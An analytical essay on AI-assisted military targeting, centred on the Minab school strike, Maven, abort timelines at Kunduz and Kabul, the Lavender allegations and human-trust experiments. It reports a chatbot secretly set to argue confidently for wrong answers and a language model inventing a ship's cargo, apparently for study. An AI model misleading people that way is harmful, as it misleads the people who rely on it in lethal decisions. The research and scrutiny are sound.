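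But these staff were the most likely to look for a school where the file described a naval building. An up-to-date no-strike list would also have given planners a second record to compare with the target database, maintained by people with a different purpose. A larger team might still have missed one building when reviewing the opening target list, but the cuts probably lowered the chance of catching the error, though nobody can now measure by how much.

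### What AI did and did not do

The first official accounts mostly did not blame AI. Investigators looked at whether AI models or data-processing programs were responsible, but officials told The New York Times in March that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably human error. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on one. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because software can process far more imagery and public information than human analysts can.

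There is strong evidence that people created the false description. The description dates from before Maven existed, when the building was still part of the base, and no published account suggests that a language model invented it. This rules out the kind of error that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship.

It is unclear what the software did with the description afterwards. The Washington Post reported that planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before the war, but its sources did not know whether the school was one of them. A planner could have noticed an old entry because Maven ranked it highly, or because an officer copied it from an existing plan.

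Bloomberg published its account of the Pentagon's unreleased review in September. According to Erfan's summary, investigators attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. Maven had reduced the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, which overstates his own text, where AI is one of several causes.

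Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company's position is reasonable on its own terms, because a program that displays a false entry faithfully has not malfunctioned. But it means that some staff were relying on Maven for a check which, according to its maker, was not its job. Albergotti's sources had said in March that the military's AI was mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed ones already on file. So the ability of AI to detect such changes in principle was no protection at Minab. (Palantir has since added a function for re-reviewing the intelligence behind a target.)

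The Bloomberg and CNN accounts seem to conflict. CNN reported that commanders bypassed software warnings that the intelligence was old, while Bloomberg reported that staff waited for a warning from Maven that never came. The alerts may have appeared in the program analysts use to develop targets but not in the one planners use to build strike lists. Or they may have given only the age of each entry, while staff expected Maven to detect that this one conflicted with newer evidence. Nobody has published enough detail to choose between these explanations. Under the first, information would again have failed to reach the system where it was needed, this time a few days before the strike rather than seven years before.

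Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. This is mostly right, though the way staff relied on AI was part of that process. The March accounts mostly address who created the false target, while Bloomberg's mostly addresses why nobody removed it. On why nobody removed it, Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because it draws on officials involved in a nearly complete review, while The New York Times was reporting preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. Neither account supports the claim that AI chose a school by itself.

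### The investigation and what Washington has admitted

Cohen reports that the first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, normally from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disputed this.

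One of those sources believed that senior leaders were in "damage control". In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. Those events make the suspicion plausible but don't prove it.

According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Those commanders could have used the information to check their own lists for the same error. As in 2019, knowledge of a faulty entry did not reach the people planning strikes, but this time someone had chosen to withhold it.

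A general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's report in April. The command kept it for further examination, saying the failures went back years and involved many layers. The Associated Press points out that, by comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

Official statements have been inconsistent. In early March, Trump said Iran had carried out the strike. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that this claim came from an early intelligence assessment that officials had dismissed almost immediately. In May, Admiral Cooper said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Trump said in June that "mistakes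 are made", but he later told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

Senators have repeatedly demanded the findings. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) noted that the administration had still not admitted carrying out the attack, although Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States was responsible. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which the State Department dismissed as not credible. The elections have passed with no sign that the Pentagon has released the report. On 17 November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s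 Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) was still assessing the strike's legality from the available evidence.

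## How much time a late check has

A check made shortly before a strike is limited both by the time the force can spend reviewing each target and by the time left to stop the attack. A force can have plenty of review time for each target even when there is almost no time left to stop the attack.

### Review time per target

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets works out at one every 86 seconds. If a single team had to review them all that day, one after another and without a break, it would have 1.44 minutes for each. With several teams working in parallel, each has 1.44 minutes multiplied by the number of teams, so 20 teams would have 28.8 minutes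 per target. (Twenty is only an illustration, and keeping 20 teams at work around the clock takes 40 if they do 12-hour shifts.)

Half an hour is enough to compare a recent satellite image with an older one, but probably not to send the target folder to an outside agency and get its opinion.

But this calculation can mislead, because it assumes that all the reviewing happened on the day of the strikes. Caine said the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning, and that the first salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. If the same 20 teams had spent the 30 days before the war reviewing the same 1,000 targets, they would have had more than 14 hours for each. The 86-second figure measures how fast the force was striking and is a poor guide to how long anyone had thought about a given target. A lack of time on the day also can't fully explain the Minab strike, since the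 false description had been on file for years.

Early preparation goes out of date. Defense One (2026) reported that the initial targets included Iranian ships and submarines, and a ship may have left port since a planner recorded its position. Staff therefore had to confirm at least some of the first day's targets late, even if they had prepared well.

The pace fell after the first day. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, and *The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days. These totals average one target every three to four minutes. But the later targets probably had less preparation, because planners tend to strike what they have ready first and then look for more. Reviewers may therefore have been under more pressure in the third week than on the first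 day, even though the force was striking less than half as many targets a day. Confirming this would require a breakdown of old and new targets.

An average also doesn't show how staff divide their time. If 900 of 1,000 targets are routine and need no further review, 20 teams can spend almost five hours on each of the other 100. A sensible force would work this way, but it has to know which 100 are doubtful.

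AI could in principle give reviewers more time. According to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Admiral Cooper said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. If software prepares a target folder in ten minutes instead of three hours, an analyst gains nearly three hours to check it, unless the commander asks for more targets. Cooper also described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That suggests that some of the time saved was used to produce more targets, though extra aircraft and missiles could also explain the larger scale.

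In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that people have less chance to deliberate once commanders measure success by the speed and number of strikes. This seems to describe the incentive correctly, but it is an argument about what tends to happen, and nobody has published measurements of how long reviewers in Iran took.

### The Lavender allegations

The best-known claim about review times comes from Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Fortune (2024) notes that before the war, the army had allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found that the person was a senior Hamas operative.

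In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. According to the article, officers early in the war did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone.

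According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. This does not contradict the allegation, because an officer who approves a bombing after 20 seconds has still made the decision. A direct rebuttal would need to address how long reviews took and what they covered. But the 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person's account of their own practice, so treating it as an average for the army would be a mistake.

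According to the same investigation, about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked were errors, including some who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number from one. Checking that the target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. It would miss the error when a man is marked because he shares a militant's name, even if the reviewer spent 20 minutes on that check.

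More time helps only if the reviewer can use it to look at evidence. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, makes a similar point about the American system, describing a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide. Giving that reviewer an hour would fix only the last of these problems.

### The time left to stop an attack

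Once an attack is under way, a correction prevents harm only if four steps together take less time than remains:

**detecting the error + passing it on + deciding + recalling the weapon < time remaining**

The time available for a late check begins when evidence of the error first becomes available, for example when a child walks into view of a drone's camera. Somebody has to notice the child, reach a person with authority over the strike, and persuade that person to stop it. The order then has to reach the crew or the weapon and take effect. The law of war requires forces to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military, but they can do so only while there is still time to complete these steps.

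The total time matters, so a quick decision doesn't help if the warning sits with the wrong office for ten minutes. The decision step also depends on people's willingness to interrupt. President Trump's final order for the Iran operation, as Caine relayed it, was "Operation Epic Fury approved. No aborts. Good luck." He presumably meant that the operation as a whole would go ahead, and the order need not have prevented anyone from cancelling a single strike. Still, it would not have encouraged a junior officer with doubts to interrupt.

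Suppose it takes one minute to notice an error, five to report it, two to decide what to do and one to send the order. Whether nine minutes is fast enough depends mostly on the weapon.

A late check has the most time when a crewed aircraft carries the weapon. A jet takes 72 minutes to fly 600 miles at 500 miles an hour, and its crew can turn back at any point before they release the weapon. A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres then takes only about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and the crew generally can't redirect it if it steers itself to fixed coordinates.

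A drone crew can wait over a target for hours, but its missile takes only seconds to arrive. *Cleared hot*, Thompson's Air Force article about the Predator and Reaper drones, describes two ways to stop an attack after it has been ordered. The crew can hold fire or, once the missile is launched, the operator can move the laser that guides it so that it lands where there is no risk of hitting civilians. In a city there may be no such place within reach, and the operator has very little time to look for one.

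The Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 550 miles an hour. Its manufacturer, RTX, gives its range as 1,000 miles in *Modern, mature, powerful*, a distance it would cover in 109 minutes. A 300-mile flight would take 33 minutes. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, controllers can use a satellite link to redirect the Block IV version, which entered service in 2004, to any of 15 pre-programmed alternative targets or to any GPS coordinates. CSIS adds that it can loiter in flight for hours.

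Raytheon (2015) described a test of this ability. A missile launched from a US destroyer photographed an area and sent the picture to fleet headquarters. It then circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a Navy test range.

So controllers may still be able to divert a Tomahawk after launch. In DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, the Navy officer in charge of the programme presented the satellite link as a way to switch from one target to another, but controllers could use the same command to send a missile away from a school and into open ground. They would need to know which missile was heading for the school, which might be hard to find out on a day when ships were firing large salvos.

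| Weapon | Example of time in flight | Can someone stop it? | Would a nine-minute correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft before release | 72 minutes for 600 miles | Yes, if the crew can be reached | Yes, if it starts at least 75 miles from the target |
| Bomb guided to fixed coordinates | 35 seconds from 6,000 metres | Generally not | No |
| Drone's laser-guided missile | About 20 seconds | Yes, if there is a safe place to steer it | No |
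| Tomahawk Block IV | 33 minutes for 300 miles | Yes, by satellite link | Yes, if it starts at least 83 miles from the target |

The nine-minute figure is invented, and real corrections can take much longer. The Decoder reports that in the extreme case, Minab, an analyst had noticed the changes years before the strike.

### Kunduz, 2015

Two American strikes in Afghanistan give some idea of how long the four steps take. People made the mistakes in both strikes, and the official accounts do not attribute them to AI.

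On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target while firing cannon from its side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Its crew thought they were firing on a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

The aircrew in the Kunduz airstrike had plenty of time to check the target. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that they circled for more than an hour, doubted that this was the right building and repeatedly asked the special forces team on the ground for confirmation. But the team's air controller could not see the building and so had less evidence than the crew did.

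MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US officials four days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew did not have this information. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) that the aircraft had taken off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike information. Its electronic messaging equipment then failed in flight.

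One minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not realise the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell said a contributing failure was the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the list. A simple program could have checked the coordinates almost instantly, but a person who had to find and search the list might well have needed more than a minute.

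Firing on the MSF hospital in Kunduz began at 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF told several US officials that it was under attack, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. It was not clear at first who was firing. Officials relayed messages through several levels of command until the special forces commander on the ground understood what was happening and halted the strike at about 2:38.

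The first warning came 11 minutes into the attack and took another 19 minutes to have any effect. The crew only had to stop shooting, so almost all of the delay came from passing on the warning and working out which aircraft it concerned. A Tomahawk travels about 170 miles in 19 minutes, so a warning this slow would be too late for any missile already within that distance of its target.

Accounts differ on how the attack ended. In Campbell's earlier statement, officers realised the mistake at 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing, so the warning would not have prevented any of the shooting. MSF (2015), drawing on staff interviews and phone records, estimated that the strikes lasted for an hour or more. Its log includes a text at 2:56 insisting that the strikes stop and another at 3:13 reporting that they had. The investigators' figure of 30 minutes and nine seconds looks like a precise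 record of the gunship's firing, so it is probably more accurate for the shooting itself, but it doesn't explain MSF's later messages. In all of these accounts, the warning came too late for most of the victims.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The military believed he was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members three days earlier.

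General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, gave the official timeline in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). Staff had watched the car for about eight hours. It backed into a compound at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. McKenzie said this "was not a rushed strike" but later in the briefing spoke of "extreme time pressure".

Both descriptions can be accurate. The staff had all day to study the car but only a couple of minutes to study the compound where it had stopped, because they wrongly believed that the car could reach the airport, three kilometres away, within moments.

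*Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt et al., 2022) describes drone footage in which a blurry, shorter figure stands beside a taller one about two and a half minutes before the explosion. Footage from a second drone shakes about 21 seconds before the explosion, which may mark the launch. That would have left a little over two minutes to notice the child and hold fire.

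Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that a child was visible two minutes before launch but that no one had noticed the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Said told reporters that the child was "100 per cent not obvious" and that "you have to be looking for it", as quoted by the NZ Herald. He was judging footage he could study without time pressure, so the operators had a worse chance of noticing the child than the two minutes suggest.

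Three sources told CNN that the CIA had also warned that civilians were probably in the area, possibly including children inside the car. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the warning came just after the launch, seconds before impact. It isn't clear whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it had decided to fire. If it had not, the analysts had no way of knowing how urgent their message was.

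In principle the operator could still have steered the missile away, but would have had to receive and believe the warning within about 20 seconds and find an empty place to aim at. The footage also shows children in the street outside the compound. Two witnesses said they learned of the civilians only 20 and 25 minutes after the strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

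### What only a late check can see

The Kabul strike also shows why a force can't do all its checking early. Relatives said some of the children ran out to greet Ahmadi when he got home, and one climbed into the car. A review that morning could have prevented the strike by establishing that he was an aid worker, but it could not have determined who would be standing next to his car at 4:53.

Facts about a target change at different speeds. A building may keep the same use for decades, so analysts can usually check what it is well in advance. Who is inside may change within minutes, and a mobile missile launcher can drive away between approval and launch. For facts like these, even a careful early check is almost worthless, and only one made shortly before the strike will help.

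Waiting can also make an attack safer. The team in Kabul fired when it did partly because the car had stopped, which the team expected to reduce the risk to civilians. Given what the team believed, this was a reasonable choice, although the car had stopped at what turned out to be a family home. Drones are useful for this kind of waiting because they can stay over a target for hours. An Air Force major quoted by Thompson said this allowed crews to build an in-depth picture and make sure a target was hostile.

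A later check can draw on more information but leaves less time to act. If stopping an attack takes nine minutes, a reviewer who notices a problem in the last nine minutes is too late to stop it. The best time for the final check is therefore just before that limit, with some margin for delay. If the force cuts its stopping time to two minutes by giving the people watching the target a direct line to the crew, it can keep watching for seven more minutes. Faster communication therefore improves both the information and the chance of acting on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found "communication breakdowns" among the causes of the civilian casualties in Kabul and recommended better sharing of information during operations.

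A long flight time allows extra time for checking if someone is watching the site and can redirect the missile. If nobody watches the site after launch, a missile that flies for 33 minutes arrives on the basis of information that is at least 33 minutes old.

Sometimes a force can't wait for a better view. One drone pilot told Thompson that he had fired on enemy fighters who were attacking friendly troops from 15 metres away. At Kunduz, headquarters believed the soldiers on the ground needed immediate protection, and Campbell said this belief added to the confusion. A planned strike on a fixed building is seldom that urgent, so staff can usually work out what the building is days ahead and use the last minutes to look for people.

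## How people judge a machine's recommendation

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can misjudge the software's recommendation. Some people trust the software too much, which is called automation bias, while others rely on it less than its reliability warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. Critics of AI-assisted targeting mostly worry about automation bias, but recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found little of it, while experiments with chatbots found a lot. Much of the difference probably depends on whether people had their own evidence to compare with the machine's answer.

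### How over-reliance and aversion work

An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. The analyst who passed on a chatbot's false account of the Chinese ship's cargo seems to have made one. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Staff at Central Command may have made one before the Minab strike if, as Bloomberg reported, they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence and it did not. An approval procedure is badly suited to catching omissions because it requires people to respond to what is on the screen.

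Both errors usually start when an analyst searches less. Without software, the analyst has to look at the imagery, but when software is nearly always right, checking the imagery seems redundant. The analyst gradually stops, and for a long time nothing goes wrong. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* calls this "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted the answer.

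Software can also narrow a decision even when no one trusts it too much. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which the system shows a single best target after filtering out the competing hypotheses. A commander may examine that target carefully and never learn that the evidence had another explanation. Training the commander to be sceptical would do little to prevent this.

Relying on AI can also weaken people's own skills, though this takes longer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced the AI, and in about 22 percent of unaided examinations afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients may also have differed between the two periods. If image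 analysts lose skill in the same way, their checks will get weaker over the years while the procedure stays the same. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring such effects.

Algorithm aversion can do just as much harm. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Those with more reason to worry about how others saw them followed it less often, and when they overrode it, their own answers were right only about 25 percent of the time. An officer whose colleagues are watching might have a similar motive to overrule the software.

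Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give a deadlier example. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. (The Navy's own inquiry made a narrower finding, that the system's data correctly showed a climbing aircraft while the crew reported a descending one.)

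Distrusting the machine is not always the cautious choice. A reviewer who rejects a recommendation to strike may save a building full of people, but one who dismisses the software's warning that a warehouse has become a school makes a strike on it more likely.

### What West Point may have changed

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from a survey experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

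Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they saw a recommendation after answering, which was randomly right or wrong, and could keep their answer or switch. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

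In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets followed the AI's bad advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent, but these percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

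The cadets' training, which includes the basics of AI and of military decision-making, may not explain the difference between them and the public. The study has no measurement of the cadets before they arrived at West Point, and they may already have differed from the public because they chose to apply and were selected. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than guessing between two options. People who can see the answer for themselves have less use for a machine's recommendation. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at this task probably doesn't explain all of it. Other factors could also contribute, since the cadets took the test three years later, were all at one American institution, and were 72 percent male, against 43 percent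 of the public.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The public hardly reacted to the adviser's testing status or to whether it was an AI. If training explains the difference between the groups, it taught cadets to consider how good the adviser was, which is probably more useful than general suspicion of AI. In targeting, though, this would help only if the screen showed how well the software had performed on that kind of target.

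Training does not seem to have made cadets more willing to take good advice. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's as algorithm aversion, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures look inflated because they count any round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch, which seems to include rounds where the participant had already given the right answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so one would expect about 524 rounds. The published total is 516, so the researchers can't have excluded many. They acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

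Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey suggests that a little training could lead people to rely too much on AI. The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Many of Maven's more than 100,000 users may well be in the middle group.

The cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct themselves in rounds without a recommendation. The classic measurement comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. In their experiment, 80 students flew a simple flight simulation and watched its gauges, some with a computer that was supposed to announce anything needing a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right but the computer could be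 wrong. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students did it anyway about 65 percent of the time, and many did not check the gauges, which were visible throughout.

### Soldiers who distrusted the system

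*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

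Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is one study with clear limitations. He also criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming, without evidence, that commanders will defer to AI. This is a fair criticism of much of the writing on the subject.

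But the experiment, as he describes it, compared trust in two sources and does not establish how often soldiers catch a mistake. If they approved 80 percent of bad strikes proposed by human officers and 70 percent of those proposed by the AI (both figures are invented), the comparison would show algorithm aversion even though they had approved most of the bad strikes. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and they had no queue of other targets waiting.

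In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without vision AI, which detects objects and labels them on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, at least in fairly simple scenes where people were confident in what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* suggests that people may sometimes give such a tool's output no weight at all.

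Both results are good news for a reviewer who can see the target clearly. They apply less to the tasks for which forces most want AI, such as searching thousands of images or summarising messages in a language the analyst doesn't speak. In those tasks, the person usually has no clear view of their own to rely on.

### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

Chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, and people seem to treat these answers differently from a label on an aircraft. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some work. Most could choose to consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting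 wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

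Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgement as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still directing the reasoning. The experiment measured which answers people gave and how confident they were, so Defense One overstates the finding when it says that users rely on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Participants' high confidence suggests that many had not noticed any problem.

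The 80 percent figure should also be read with caution because it describes people who wanted help. They chose when to open the chat, and probably did so more often when they were stuck. They also had little reason to suspect that the researchers had set the chatbot up to mislead them. Still, an analyst with an unfamiliar intercept and a deadline also wants help and has little reason to expect sabotage.

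In Wharton (2026), the school's own account of the research, Shaw suggests one reason for the effect. Human experts show uncertainty, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts listeners to check, but the faulty chatbot did none of these things.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a study in which researchers watched 77 people use a language model containing plausible falsehoods for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The study appears to be *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). According to that summary, participants who relied on the model least read the task carefully and worked through the material in detail, while those who relied on it most skipped the reading and copied whole paragraphs. Some of the latter hesitated over a false statement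 and then accepted it. Supervisors might find such hesitation worth recording, because it isn't visible in a finished intelligence report.

Most of these experiments give people a choice between two answers, but a targeting officer can also say that the evidence isn't good enough yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to do this, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. That is worrying for a late check, because "I don't know" is often the right answer about an old target and is enough to delay the strike.

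### What makes errors easier or harder to notice

Time pressure makes people less accurate, though not always by making them more trusting. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. But people who consulted the faulty chatbot followed it about as often with the limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). In pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure reduced the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one by about 12 points, to 6.2 percent. More people rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave another wrong one. In a strike decision, such a reviewer might still help, because rejecting a bad target stops the strike even if the reason is wrong.

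*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts relied more on an AI's advice under time pressure. The 28 participants judged tissue images and could then revise their estimates towards the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The change is modest, but these were specialists working in their own field.

More time doesn't necessarily improve judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer tended to trust themselves more, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the same experiment, higher stakes tended to make people defer more to wrong advice, although the trend was weak. This fits poorly with the Israeli result and with the common claim that people grow wary of machines when a lot depends on the decision.

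**Workload.** In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it misses errors in cases that look easy, and the naval building at Minab would have looked like an easy case. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews alleged there to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure for numbers and fatigue.

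A more reliable system can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because people stop checking when they rarely find a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Better software can also create a less familiar problem for reviewers who keep checking, because a larger share of their objections will be mistaken. Suppose they follow 80 percent of wrong recommendations and override 7.3 percent of right ones, as the people who consulted the chatbot did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, 1,000 recommendations contain 100 errors. The reviewers stop 20 of these and about 66 good recommendations, so roughly three out of four objections are mistaken. If the software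 is right 99 percent of the time, they stop 2 errors and 72 good recommendations. A commander who sees that nearly every objection is a false alarm will learn to discount them, including the correct ones. The rates come from people solving puzzles and would differ in a targeting team, but better software will have this effect unless reviewers hardly ever reject a good recommendation.

**Explanations.** Many designers hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the software gives reasons for its recommendations. The evidence is mixed, partly because "explanation" covers very different things. According to Shereshevsky, giving Israeli personnel more detailed information eliminated the gap between their trust in the AI and their trust in human officers. Shereshevsky writes in the abstract that explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". That may be true, but an explanation that makes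 people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are sound.

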